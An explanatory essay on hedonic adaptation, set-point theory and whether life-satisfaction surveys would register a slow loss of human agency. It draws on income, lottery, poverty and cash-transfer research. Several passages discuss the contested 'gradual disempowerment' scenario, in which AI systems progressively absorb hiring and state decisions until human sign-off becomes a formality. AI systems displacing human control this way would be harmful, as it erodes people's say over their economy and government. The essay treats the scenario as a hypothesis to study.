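# Hedonic adaptation and what well-being surveys can miss about lost agency

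## What do well-being surveys ask, and why might they miss a loss of control?

Hedonic adaptation is any process that weakens the emotional effect of a good or bad circumstance while the circumstance persists. For example, a family that moves to a flat with a balcony might have coffee there every morning of the first summer, but hardly think about the balcony two summers later. Psychologists have looked for the same fading after pay rises, weddings, injuries and bereavements, mainly by asking people to rate their own lives and feelings. These ratings measure what psychologists call subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction (a person's overall judgement of their life) and affect (their day-to-day moods and emotions).

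Statistical offices now collect such ratings too, so adaptation is a problem for governments as well as psychologists. If people get used to a loss, a later survey may not show it. Some AI researchers fear a loss that could go unnoticed in this way, in which AI systems gradually take over work and decisions until people have little say over the economy, the state and culture. Whether well-being surveys would detect it depends partly on what they ask.

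### The questions

The standard question on life satisfaction is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents pick a number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, recommends this wording to national statistical offices. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) makes it the primary measure, the one to keep if a survey has room for only one. The phrase "these days" is deliberately loose because the OECD wants a considered judgement, not a report of the respondent's mood at that moment. The OECD also tells survey designers to put the question near the start of the interview and away from items on health or household finances, because people work out their answer when asked and what they have just been thinking about can affect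 it.

Another common question, the Cantril ladder, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The top step is the best possible life "for you" and the bottom step is the worst. People say which step they stand on now and which they expect to stand on in about five years. The American psychologist Hadley Cantril published the question in 1965, and the polling company Gallup uses it around the world. Gallup considers it a strength that respondents decide for themselves what the best and worst possible lives are.

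Questions on affect cover the previous day. The OECD asks people to rate how happy, worried, calm and sad they felt, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). Gallup asks yes-or-no questions about whether people felt enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress or anger during much of the day, and whether they felt rested, laughed, or were treated with respect. One day is a poor sample of a person's life, so the method needs many respondents. The OECD advises against using its affect questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000.

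Many surveys also ask whether people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again from 0 to 10. The OECD classes this as a measure of eudaimonia, a sense of worth, meaning and purpose, which it treats as a third component of subjective well-being alongside life satisfaction and affect. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) covers all three components with four questions: how satisfied people are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. The Government Statistical Service's *Personal wellbeing harmonised standard* sets out the same four questions for other British surveys.

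None of these questions mentions control, but a few others come closer. Gallup asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The OECD's longer module on eudaimonia asks people how much they agree, on the same 11-point scale, with the statement "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life." Both record what people believe about their freedom. Gallup also asks about something people do, which is whether they have voiced an opinion to a public official in the past month, but the answer doesn't show whether the official took any notice.

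### Who runs the surveys, and what governments do with them

The largest of these surveys is the Gallup World Poll. According to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026), the poll typically surveys about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of more than 150 countries and areas, in many countries once a year. The Wellbeing Research Centre at the University of Oxford publishes the annual World Happiness Report in partnership with Gallup and others. The report's latest country rankings are in a chapter by Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (2026), which draws on World Poll data.

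Where Gallup interviews people face to face, it draws a new sample each time. The poll can therefore show whether a country's average has changed, but not how one person's answers change over time. Researchers need a panel study for that, in which they question the same people repeatedly and can compare their answers before and after an event.

According to the OECD, close to 90% of its member states now measure life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys. Britain's well-being programme began in November 2010, and the ONS says it aims to provide a trusted set of national statistics on how people, communities and the country are doing.

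Britain also puts a monetary value on the answers, using a unit called the WELLBY, or well-being adjusted life year. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines it as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* gives a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. A programme that lifts 1,000 people by half a point for two years therefore yields 1,000 WELLBYs, worth £13 million. The Treasury issued its well-being guidance in 2021 as a supplement to the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, telling the Commons in June 2026 that the February 2026 update to the Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing".

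Life satisfaction scores can influence policy decisions. If a policy took control away from people but left their life satisfaction unchanged, a calculation based on these scores would show no loss. Officials would have to notice the loss of control some other way and count it separately.

### Adaptation, agency and felt control

The idea of adaptation comes from the study of the senses. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, give the example of a person who walks into a dark room and at first sees almost nothing. Within minutes they see more detail, though the room is just as dark, because their eyes have become more sensitive. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against their adaptation level, the level that feels neutral, and that this level is a weighted geometric mean of past stimuli.

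If every lift counts equally, someone who has lifted a 2 kg object and an 8 kg object judges a 5 kg bag against their geometric mean, 4 kg, so the bag feels heavy. After two more lifts of 16 kg each, the mean is 8 kg and the same bag feels light. Helson thought this principle applied well beyond weights. If it applied to control over one's life, people would feel that roughly as much say as they had recently had was normal, and their standard of comparison would fall during a long decline in control.

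Agency is the ability of a person or group to make choices that affect what happens to them. A nurse who can swap a night shift with a colleague has agency over her week. Felt control is how much control people believe they have. A pedestrian who presses a crossing button and sees the light change can feel that she stopped the traffic, even if the light runs on a timer.

If the lights at that crossing run on a fixed timer, the pedestrian feels in control but has no agency, since the light would have changed at the same second anyway. People can also have more agency than they think. A man whose benefit claim has failed may have a right of appeal that often succeeds, but never use it because he assumes that nobody reads the letters. Agency can change without any change in how much control people feel. If a city disconnected every crossing button overnight and the waits stayed about the same,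 pedestrians would feel as much in charge as they had the day before.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over the work and decisions that gave people influence. For example, a firm might let software sort its job applications, then draw up the shortlist, then recommend whom to hire and at what pay, with a manager signing off every time. After some years, the managers have stopped disagreeing with the recommendations and could not explain them. Their approval has become a formality, although nobody ever decided to hand over hiring. Kulveit and colleagues imagine something similar for whole states, where citizens keep voting but the decisions that matter no longer depend on them. This is a contested hypothesis about the future,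 and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios. If it did happen, people could easily go on feeling in control after they had lost agency, because they could still vote, just as they can still press the crossing button.

### The argument

The worry about well-being surveys comes down to three premises and a conclusion that rests on them.

1. People adapt to many lasting changes in their lives.
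2. Surveys record how people feel after they have adapted.
3. A slow loss of agency is a change of this kind, or people never feel it at all.
4. Steady scores are therefore weak evidence that agency is intact.

Each of the three premises could fail. The first premise covers many cases but not all, and if losing control is an exception, the rest of the argument has little support. The second depends on timing, because a yearly survey will reach some people while they are still adapting, and if the losses continue, there may always be a recent one that hurts. The third is true if people feel the loss and get over it, or if there was never anything to get over. These are different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

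A steady well-being score is evidence that people still have their agency only to the extent that steady scores are more likely when people have it than when they have lost it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores hold steady in nine out of ten countries where people keep their agency and in eight out of ten where they lose it. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a steady score should then move from 50% to only about 53% confidence that agency is intact, so the score is weak evidence. If scores held steady in only one out of ten countries where people lost their agency, the same observation would raise the observer's confidence to 90%. The dispute is over which of these two situations is closer to the truth, which is an empirical question.

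The conclusion applies only to steady scores, and a falling score could still be a useful warning. The surveys may also measure satisfaction accurately, since someone who has less control than before may be just as satisfied with her life. Any mistake would lie in taking her steady rating as a sign that she still has a say.

### Four ways a score can stay level

A level score after a real loss can come about in four ways, and a simplified formula keeps them apart:

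$$R = s(B - wL + G)$$

Here *R* is the number a person reports and *B* is how she would feel without the loss. *L* is the size of the loss of agency, and *w* is how strongly it affects her feelings at the time of the survey. *G* is any gain from elsewhere, and *s* is the rule she uses to turn a feeling into a number from 0 to 10.

Suppose a shop worker used to settle her shifts with her manager, but scheduling software now sets them. She rated her life at 7 before the change and at 7 again two years later.

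**The feeling recovers.** She resented the software for six months and then stopped minding. In the formula, *w* started high and fell towards zero. This is hedonic adaptation in the strict sense, and her 7 accurately reflects how she feels. A panel study with an interview during those six months would have recorded the temporary drop in her score.

**The answer scale shifts.** She still feels worse than she did, but what she means by 7 has changed. Researchers call it scale recalibration when the meaning of a number changes for a person without an equal change in feeling. Here *w* stays where it was and *s* moves. The Cantril ladder seems open to this by design, since its top step is the best life possible "for you". If she no longer imagines a life in which she picks her own hours, the top step now represents a worse life than it used to, and she can choose the same step as before while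 feeling worse.

**The loss never reaches awareness.** The software asks her to enter her preferences each week but doesn't use them. Her shifts suit her about as often as before, so she believes she still influences them. She has lost agency but still feels in control, and *w* was zero from the first day. No question about her feelings could reveal the loss, however well it was worded. The loss could still hurt her later through its consequences, for example if the software starts giving her night shifts, and her score might then fall without her knowing why.

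**Another gain offsets the loss.** She minds the loss as much as ever, but the firm has raised her pay, and *G* has grown enough to cancel *wL*. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of this for a whole economy, in which growth and apparent prosperity hide people's loss of economic influence. The average score alone can't separate the two effects, but a researcher could in principle do so by comparing workers who got both the software and the raise with workers who got only one of them.

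The numbered argument includes only recovery and unawareness. Recalibration and offsetting gains separately support the same conclusion, so steady scores could be weak evidence of agency even if people adapted to nothing. All four can also occur together in one person. A national average can stay level even when some people lose a good deal of control and feel the loss, if others have a good year for unrelated reasons.

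## Does each person have a fixed level of happiness?

Panel studies have considerably weakened the theory that each person has a fixed level of happiness and always returns to it, though part of the theory survives. Many psychologists believed it for decades. If it were true of everyone, life satisfaction scores could never show a lasting loss of any kind.

### From a neutral point to a personal set point

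Helson's adaptation level was mainly a theory of perception. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied it systematically to happiness. They proposed that an event feels good only if it is better than what a person is used to. The person then gets used to it, so the pleasure fades and only a further improvement can bring it back. They called this the hedonic treadmill. As Luhmann and Intelisano describe the theory, people compare an event with their own past, with other parts of their lives and, above all, with what other people have. A raise can still disappoint someone whose co-workers earn more.

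Brickman and Campbell accepted some odd consequences of their theory. People with low standards would find most things pleasantly surprising, so "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". Governments could not make a population happier for long, because people would get used to whatever had improved. The average person would be neither happy nor unhappy, whatever her circumstances.

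In 1989, Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing dropped the idea of a neutral point. In their dynamic equilibrium theory, each person has a normal level of well-being that depends partly on personality. It tends to be higher for extraverts and lower for people high in neuroticism, who are prone to worry and low moods. Personality also affects what happens to people, since extraverts experience more good events and neurotic people more bad ones. An event changes someone's well-being only if it is unusual for her, and then only for a while. A promotion would do little for a woman whose career has gone well for years, but it could lift someone who rarely gets good news.

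The term "set point" came from David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who studied twins. In 1996 they estimated that the stable component of well-being, the part left after averaging out temporary ups and downs, is 80% heritable. Writers often quote this figure without the words "stable component". For well-being in general, Luhmann and Intelisano report an average heritability estimate of 30% to 40%. The two figures are compatible. One meta-analysis they review attributes 52% of the variation in life satisfaction to stable influences. If genes explained 80% of that stable variation and none of the rest, they would explain about 42% of the total.

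Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences, so even a figure of 80% would not mean that anyone's happiness is fixed. Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose in many countries as diets improved, which weakens Lykken and Tellegen's suggestion that "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". A change that affects everyone equally doesn't alter the differences between people, so twin studies cannot rule out that a loss shared by a whole population would make everyone in it less happy.

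### A model of how feelings fade

Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, set out a simple model of the process. It has two equations:

$$AL_t = aX_{t-1} + (1-a)AL_{t-1}$$

$$u_t = c + f(X_t - AL_t)$$

The first equation describes the adaptation level, *AL*, which is what a person is used to. *X* is the level of some circumstance, such as income, and *t* is the period, which could be a day or a year. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. If *a* is 1, people compare each period only with the one before. If *a* is 0, experience never changes their adaptation level.

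The second equation gives the felt response, *u*. The function *f* turns the gap between the present circumstance and the adaptation level into a feeling. *f* is zero when there is no gap and never falls as the circumstance improves. The constant *c* is how good or bad the circumstance feels apart from any comparison.

Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the model with a week of sales by an encyclopedia salesman who is used to selling three a day. They set *a* at 0.5, leave out *c* and let the feeling equal the gap.

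| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (*X*) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level (*AL*) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Felt response (*u*) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A salesman sells five encyclopedias on Tuesday and five on Friday. He is pleased on Tuesday because he is used to selling three, but disappointed on Friday because selling twelve on Wednesday raised his standard. Over the weekend he keeps selling five a day, and it bothers him less each day.

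With *c* at zero, any constant level of sales eventually feels neutral, which is the hedonic treadmill. Frederick and Loewenstein add *c* because some experiences need no comparison to feel good or bad. An average pizza still tastes good, while an exam grade pleases or disappoints mostly by comparison with earlier grades. If a circumstance stays the same long enough, the adaptation level comes to match it, *f* shrinks to zero and only *c* remains. Suppose a chronic pain has a *c* of −2. The sufferer's response might start at −6 and improve for a year, but it would settle at −2 and never reach zero.

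The worry that surveys can miss lost control depends heavily on the value of *c* for having little control. If *c* is close to zero, people will stop minding, but if it is well below zero, they will feel worse for as long as they notice they have little say.

Feelings can also fade because a person becomes less sensitive to differences of any size, which Frederick and Loewenstein call desensitisation. The two equations leave this out. Frederick and Loewenstein compare it with a shifting adaptation level by imagining a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is miserable, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once his adaptation level has shifted, the small cell feels normal and the extra two feet seem well worth having, because people are most sensitive to differences close to what they are used to. Desensitisation would also make him less miserable, but he wouldn't care much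 about the bigger cell.

Both prisoners might report the same life satisfaction, yet they would react differently if the guards moved them to a five-foot cell. People who lose control over their lives in stages may differ in the same way. Those whose standards had dropped would still object to the next loss, while those who had become desensitised might not.

Frederick and Loewenstein acknowledge that the model is too simple in some respects. It gives old experiences less and less weight, but some memories continue to affect people strongly. They cite the memoirs of Russians who lost their fortunes when they fled the 1917 revolution and felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept judging their circumstances by their former wealth. Expectations matter too. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, presumably because they have begun to compare their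 cell with freedom. People may also adapt faster to improvements than to losses, which would require a different *a* for each.

### The lottery winners and the accident victims

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 controls who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted both results because they thought ordinary pleasures would seem dull next to the thrill of winning, and that winners would get used to the pleasures money bought.

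The accident victims, who had been injured within the past year, rated their happiness at 2.96 on average. Frederick and Loewenstein note that this was above the midpoint of the five-point scale, and that many people have taken it as proof of remarkable adaptation. In popular accounts, paralysed people are about as happy as everyone else.

The accident victims in the 1978 study were significantly less happy than the controls. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon used its figures to calculate a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. If happiness in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 77% of the controls would have been happier than the average victim. The abstract of the 1978 paper doesn't mention the gap, which may help explain why so many retellings leave it out.

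The result for the winners is also weak, because each group had only 22 people. A standard power calculation suggests that with groups this small, the researchers would have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation about six times out of ten. Winning could have made people noticeably happier without the study detecting it.

A more basic problem is that the researchers compared the groups only once, after the event. Suppose a paralysed man rates his happiness at 6 out of 10 a year after his accident. He may have fallen from 8 to 3 and be partway back, he may have dropped from 8 to 6 and stayed there, or he may have been at 6 all along. A single survey can't distinguish these histories, and only the first involves adaptation. A control group doesn't solve the problem, because the groups may have differed before the event. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that personality and earlier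 well-being affect which events happen to people.

In a 1996 study, Eunkook Suh, Ed Diener and Frank Fujita found that events from more than three months earlier no longer predicted people's well-being, and concluded that the impact of most events fades within that time. Luhmann and Intelisano reject this conclusion for the same reason: the analysis compared people with different numbers of past events and did not trace how any one person's well-being changed.

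Even a panel study can miss a lasting effect if it follows only the people who experienced the event. Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Richard Lucas found that life satisfaction fell back to its earlier level after people married. But it also fell among similar people who stayed single, so the married people remained more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

### How much people's answers change over the years

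If set points are fixed, people who are more satisfied than their neighbours today should usually still be more satisfied twenty years from now. Researchers test this with a retest correlation, which compares the same people's answers on two occasions. It is close to 1 if people keep their positions relative to one another and close to 0 if earlier answers don't predict later ones. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, the correlation for both life satisfaction and affect falls as the interval grows and levels off at about 0.30, compared with about 0.60 for personality.

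The correlation levels off instead of continuing to fall towards zero, which is good evidence for some stable component. But a correlation of 0.30 is low for something supposedly fixed. Careless or moody answers explain part of this, though probably not most of it. After correcting for measurement error, Fujita and Diener, in *Life Satisfaction Set Point* (2005), estimated that the correlation still fell from 0.79 to 0.34 over 16 years.

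Fujita and Diener also looked for people whose normal level had moved. For 3,608 Germans who had rated their happiness with life every year from 1984 to 2000, they compared each person's average for the first five years with the average for the last five. The difference was significant for 24% of people, with 18% moving down and 6% moving up. If nobody's baseline had changed, about 5% should have shown a significant difference by chance. Those who changed moved by an average of 2.2 points on the 11-point scale, and almost 9% of the whole sample moved by three or more.

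Fujita and Diener concluded that life satisfaction has a "soft baseline". Psychologists had borrowed the idea of a set point from research on body weight, but Fujita and Diener found that weight was far more stable than life satisfaction, which was only about as stable as income.

The 24% may overstate how many people changed permanently. The 5% benchmark assumes that each year's answer is independent of the one before, but a bad spell can last several years. Someone who was unhappy from 1996 to 2000 and then recovered would count as having a new baseline. Still, Luhmann and Intelisano report that several analyses of long-running panels found large, lasting changes in a similar share of people, about 20%. Much of that evidence comes from the same German panel, so the analyses are not fully independent.

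More recent data show how a stable average can hide individual changes. In 2025, *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* reported on 4,999 people who had completed a standard life satisfaction questionnaire twice. The average was 27.0 both times, with a standard deviation of 5.2, and the retest correlation was 0.66. These figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Some of that variation is measurement error. With only two responses per person, the study can't distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones, so it can't settle whether set points are fixed.

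### What is left of the set point

Diener and colleagues kept the idea that people often adapt but rejected most of the rest of the hedonic treadmill theory. The baseline is above neutral, since 80% of respondents in the multinational World Values Survey described themselves as very or quite happy. It also differs from person to person, partly for genetic reasons.

They also argued that one person can have several baselines. In an Australian panel study, the retest correlation for life satisfaction fell from 0.61 after two years to 0.43 after eight, while the correlation for unpleasant feelings hardly changed (0.44 and 0.48). Satisfaction can therefore change while a person's usual level of worry and sadness stays much the same.

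People also differ in how far they adapt. In the German data, average life satisfaction returned to its old level after marriage, but some people stayed well above their baseline for years and others stayed below it. Most importantly, the baseline itself can move. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their former satisfaction even after they found new work.

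Headey also revised his own theory, which had held that personality pulls everyone back to their usual level of satisfaction. In 2008 he proposed that some personalities make lasting change more likely. Extraverts with low neuroticism have a better chance than others of an unusually good run of events, and introverts with high neuroticism run a greater risk of a bad one. He later argued that people can also change their satisfaction permanently through choices such as whom they live with, how they divide their time between work and leisure, and whether they exercise.

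Researchers still use set-point theory in this looser form. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) assumes that people generally drift back towards a baseline, but suggests that "dependent" events, those bound up with a person's own behaviour and relationships, may shift that baseline. Its examples are divorce and job loss, though job loss is an awkward fit because a factory can close regardless of what its workers do.

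The Australian psychologist Robert Cummins defends a stronger version. He compares well-being to body temperature, which the body keeps within a narrow range. He thinks people hold steady a mild background mood, which affects how satisfied they feel with their lives. Habituation, finding meaning in a setback, money and close relationships all help to protect this mood. Ordinary troubles push it towards the edge of its range but no further. Severe trouble can overwhelm these defences, and well-being then drops below its usual range until they recover.

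In *A demonstration of set-points for subjective wellbeing*, Cummins, Li and colleagues looked for set points in ten years of answers from 7,356 people and placed them between 71 and 90 on a 0–100 scale. They repeatedly removed answers that fell outside statistical limits, which leaves a narrower band of scores whether or not anything pulls people back into it. The result is a reasonable estimate of where set points lie if they exist, but weak evidence that they do. The data also came from a single question on life satisfaction, although the theory is mainly about mood.

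Cummins can explain a lasting fall in well-being as a failure of the defences, which makes his theory hard to refute unless he specifies in advance which troubles are severe enough to overwhelm them. But he and Headey may both be partly right. As Luhmann and Intelisano observe, Headey's evidence concerns life satisfaction, and mood may well behave differently. If Cummins is right about mood, surveys that ask how people felt yesterday would be less likely to detect a mild but lasting loss of control than surveys that ask how satisfied people are with their lives.

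## Do people get used to having more money?

People partly get used to a higher income, but the largest study of lottery winners suggests that some of the gain in life satisfaction lasts for many years. Income is a cleaner test of adaptation than most events, because if someone's satisfaction fades after a raise, it isn't because the raise got worse. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* points out that an extra €5,000 has the same quality every year, whereas a marriage may be more fun at the start.

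### Growth without more happiness

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that at any one time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones. Yet as a country grows richer over the decades, its average happiness doesn't trend upwards. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin's first American data ran from 1946 to 1970. When later data extended the series to 2014, the trend in happiness was still flat or slightly negative, even though real incomes had more than tripled.

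Critics deny that the trend is flat. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that Easterlin had failed to find a statistically significant link between growth and happiness, but had not shown that there was none. Satisfaction in Japan seemed flat through decades of rapid growth, but they found that the survey questions had changed over the years. In periods when the wording stayed the same, satisfaction rose with GDP. The American trend may have another explanation. Median household income has grown much more slowly than the incomes of the top tenth, so the typical American has gained less from growth than the averages suggest.

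Easterlin replied that the critics' data series were too short. He accepted that happiness rises in booms and falls in recessions, but argued that a link over a few years need not hold over several decades. He and O'Connor restated the paradox in a 2022 handbook chapter. The critics haven't conceded either, and the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has called the paradox an illusion in a co-written paper.

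### Adaptation or comparison

If the paradox is real, it has two main explanations. People may adapt to their own income, so that each raise soon feels normal. Or they may judge their income against other people's, in which case growth that raises everyone's income leaves nobody further ahead. If a woman gets a raise and her neighbours don't, adaptation would make her satisfaction rise and then fade. If she mainly compares herself with her neighbours, her satisfaction would stay higher for as long as she is ahead of them.

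Adaptation alone does not easily explain why the rich are happier than the poor at any one time. If everyone adapted fully to their own income, the two groups should be about equally happy, unless the rich kept getting bigger raises.

Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, tested both explanations on 7,812 West Germans whom a panel study had followed between 1984 and 2000. Leaving out the other influences they controlled for, their equation for life satisfaction was:

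$$LS_t = \alpha_0 \ln y_t + \alpha_1 \ln y_{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_4 \ln y_{t-4}$$

Here *y* is real household income and *t* is the year. The first coefficient, α₀, gives the effect of this year's income, and the sum of all five gives the effect of a rise that has lasted four years. If people adapt, the coefficients on past income should add up to a negative number. The researchers also allowed each person their own usual level of satisfaction, so they were in effect comparing people with themselves.

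The first coefficient was 0.23 and the other four added up to −0.15, so about 65% of the initial gain disappeared within four years. The gain was small to begin with. A permanent 50% rise in income would add 0.09 points on the 0 to 10 scale in the first year, and that gain would shrink to 0.03 points after four years.

Di Tella and colleagues measured status by the prestige of a person's job. The effect of status on happiness didn't fade and may have grown, which fits the idea that people care about their position relative to others. They also cite Erzo Luttmer's study of almost 9,000 Americans, in which a rise in local earnings reduced people's happiness about as much as a similar fall in their own income.

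The difference in adaptation between income and status is suggestive but not firm, as it was significant only at the 7% level. When the researchers used three past years instead of four, 44% of the income effect faded and the rest was clearly different from zero. Errors in reported income also tend to push estimates like these towards zero.

The dispute over national trends has lasted so long partly because the effects are so small. Average real income in the German sample rose by 12% between 1986 and 2000. Di Tella and colleagues calculate that this would have added 0.03 points to life satisfaction without adaptation and 0.01 points with it. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could easily miss a change several times larger.

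Losing income may also hurt more than simply having less. In the German data, a person whose income had just fallen by 2,721 marks to 63,195 marks a year was about as happy as someone on 60,971 marks whose income had not fallen. The researchers describe this result as exploratory.

### Lottery winners years later

A lottery win comes closer to an experiment, because chance decides who gets the money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) analyzed answers from 3,362 Swedish players, far more than the 1978 lottery study had. Statistics Sweden surveyed the players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. The researchers compared players who had the same chance of a given prize but won different amounts, and they published their analysis plan before they saw any answers. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so winners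 had no obvious reason to think about their prize when answering.

Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The effect on happiness was less than half as large, the effect on an index of mental health was smaller still, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The mental health index is the closest of the three to a measure of affect, because it is based on how often people had various good and bad feelings in the previous two weeks.

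The gain in life satisfaction seems to have come mostly from winners' finances. Holding satisfaction with finances constant shrank the effect on overall life satisfaction by 73%. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners spent the money slowly and worked only a little less.

Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that the effect was smaller for people who had won longer ago. This is good evidence against complete adaptation, but it doesn't rule out partial adaptation. Everyone in the study had won at least five years earlier, so satisfaction could have jumped after the win, fallen for three or four years and then settled at the level the survey recorded. Some fading in the first four years, as in the German panel, is therefore compatible with a lasting gain.

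The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the German figures. A $400,000 prize would add about 29% to the income a typical household in the sample could expect over the rest of the winner's life. At the Swedish rate, it would raise life satisfaction by 0.29 points. The German estimates imply that a 29% rise in income would add 0.06 points at first and 0.02 after four years. Errors in reported income may explain part of the gap, since lottery records give the exact prize.

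If the Swedish rate applied to a whole country, tripling income would add more than a point to life satisfaction and about half a point to happiness. This is a large extrapolation, and the estimate for happiness is very uncertain. Still, if American happiness really has stayed flat, people comparing themselves with their neighbours could explain why winners gain when whole countries don't, since a winner gets ahead of her neighbours.

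### Poverty and basic needs

Adaptation may also depend on how much people have to start with. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, Di Tella and MacCulloch found that higher incomes did not lead to lasting gains in happiness for wealthy Germans or for the richer half of European nations, apparently because people adapted. In the richer nations, though, adaptation could take more than five years. The patterns were different among the poor.

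Frederick and Loewenstein suggested that people don't adapt to changes in the basic necessities of survival. Research on poverty supports this. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used data on almost 54,000 people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. Life satisfaction was lower when people were poor, and lower still when their poverty was deeper. The researchers found little evidence that people adapted while they remained poor.

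One possible reason is that poverty has a large negative *c* in Frederick and Loewenstein's model, meaning it feels bad apart from any comparison with the past. Another is that poverty often gets worse over time, as people use up their savings and fall into debt. They might adapt to each new hardship, but further hardships keep their satisfaction low.

Evidence from Latin America points the other way. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) studied families in 74 slum settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The charity TECHO chose families by lottery and offered each a simple prefabricated house of 18 square metres, with a raised floor and a sound roof but no bathroom, kitchen or running water. Many of the families had been living in homes with dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic.

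At the follow-up survey, 53% of families who had not been offered a new house were satisfied with their quality of life. The offer raised this share by 20 percentage points in settlements where the new houses had been up for about 16 months, but by only 8 points where they had been up for about 24 months, so 60% of the gain had gone. The houses had hardly deteriorated in that time.

The charity used a lottery to choose the families, but not to choose which settlements got their houses first. The 60% figure therefore depends on the two groups of settlements being alike. They did look alike beforehand, with 27% of families in each group satisfied. The survey question asked about the family's quality of life "in that house", so the answers may reflect feelings about the building more than about life as a whole.

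The journal version of *The Half-Life of Happiness* forecasts that the whole gain would vanish by 28 months. Nobody surveyed the families then, and whether the forecast is right depends on how quickly the decline continued. If 60% of the remaining gain disappeared every eight months, families would still have about 2 of the original 20 points after three years.

The German and Latin American results can both be true, because the slum families got used to an improvement, while the Germans did not get used to a hardship. The German result matters more for the argument about lost agency because it suggests that people can go on minding a bad circumstance for as long as it lasts.

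### Cash every month

Guaranteed-income trials test whether people get used to a regular payment. OpenResearch, a non-profit linked to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, ran the largest recent American trial. According to Futurism, it enrolled 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois with incomes below $28,000 a year. A third received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month.

Recipients reported less stress and mental distress in the first year, but *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (Karoub, 2024) describes the improvement as lasting only that long. By the second year, researchers could rule out even very small improvements, according to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*. Some habits may have changed, as recipients were 20% less likely to say that drinking interfered with their responsibilities, according to Axios' *How extra cash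 changes lives* (2024).

OpenResearch noted that cash can't solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing. This might explain why the payments did little for mental health overall, but not why they did more in the first year than in the second. Adaptation would explain that decline. Growing worry about the payments ending would too, though that seems less likely as early as the second year.

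A later trial in Germany had a very different result. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who didn't. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had below-average incomes. The payments raised recipients' household income by 46% to 110%.

Recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and their mental health by 0.31, and both gains held roughly steady for the three years. Only the gain in satisfaction with income shrank. Recipients seem to have got used to the money while still enjoying what it allowed them to do. They slept longer, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and felt more autonomous.

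Eighteen months after the payments ended, about 95% of the average gain in an index of mental health and well-being remained. But recipients had saved about a third of the payments, or about €14,400 each, so the gain hadn't quite outlasted the money.

With only 107 recipients, the margin of error on the life satisfaction result is probably close to 0.2 standard deviations. The participants had also volunteered for a basic income trial, and recipients may have wanted it to succeed. Bohmann and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and think it is unlikely to explain the results.

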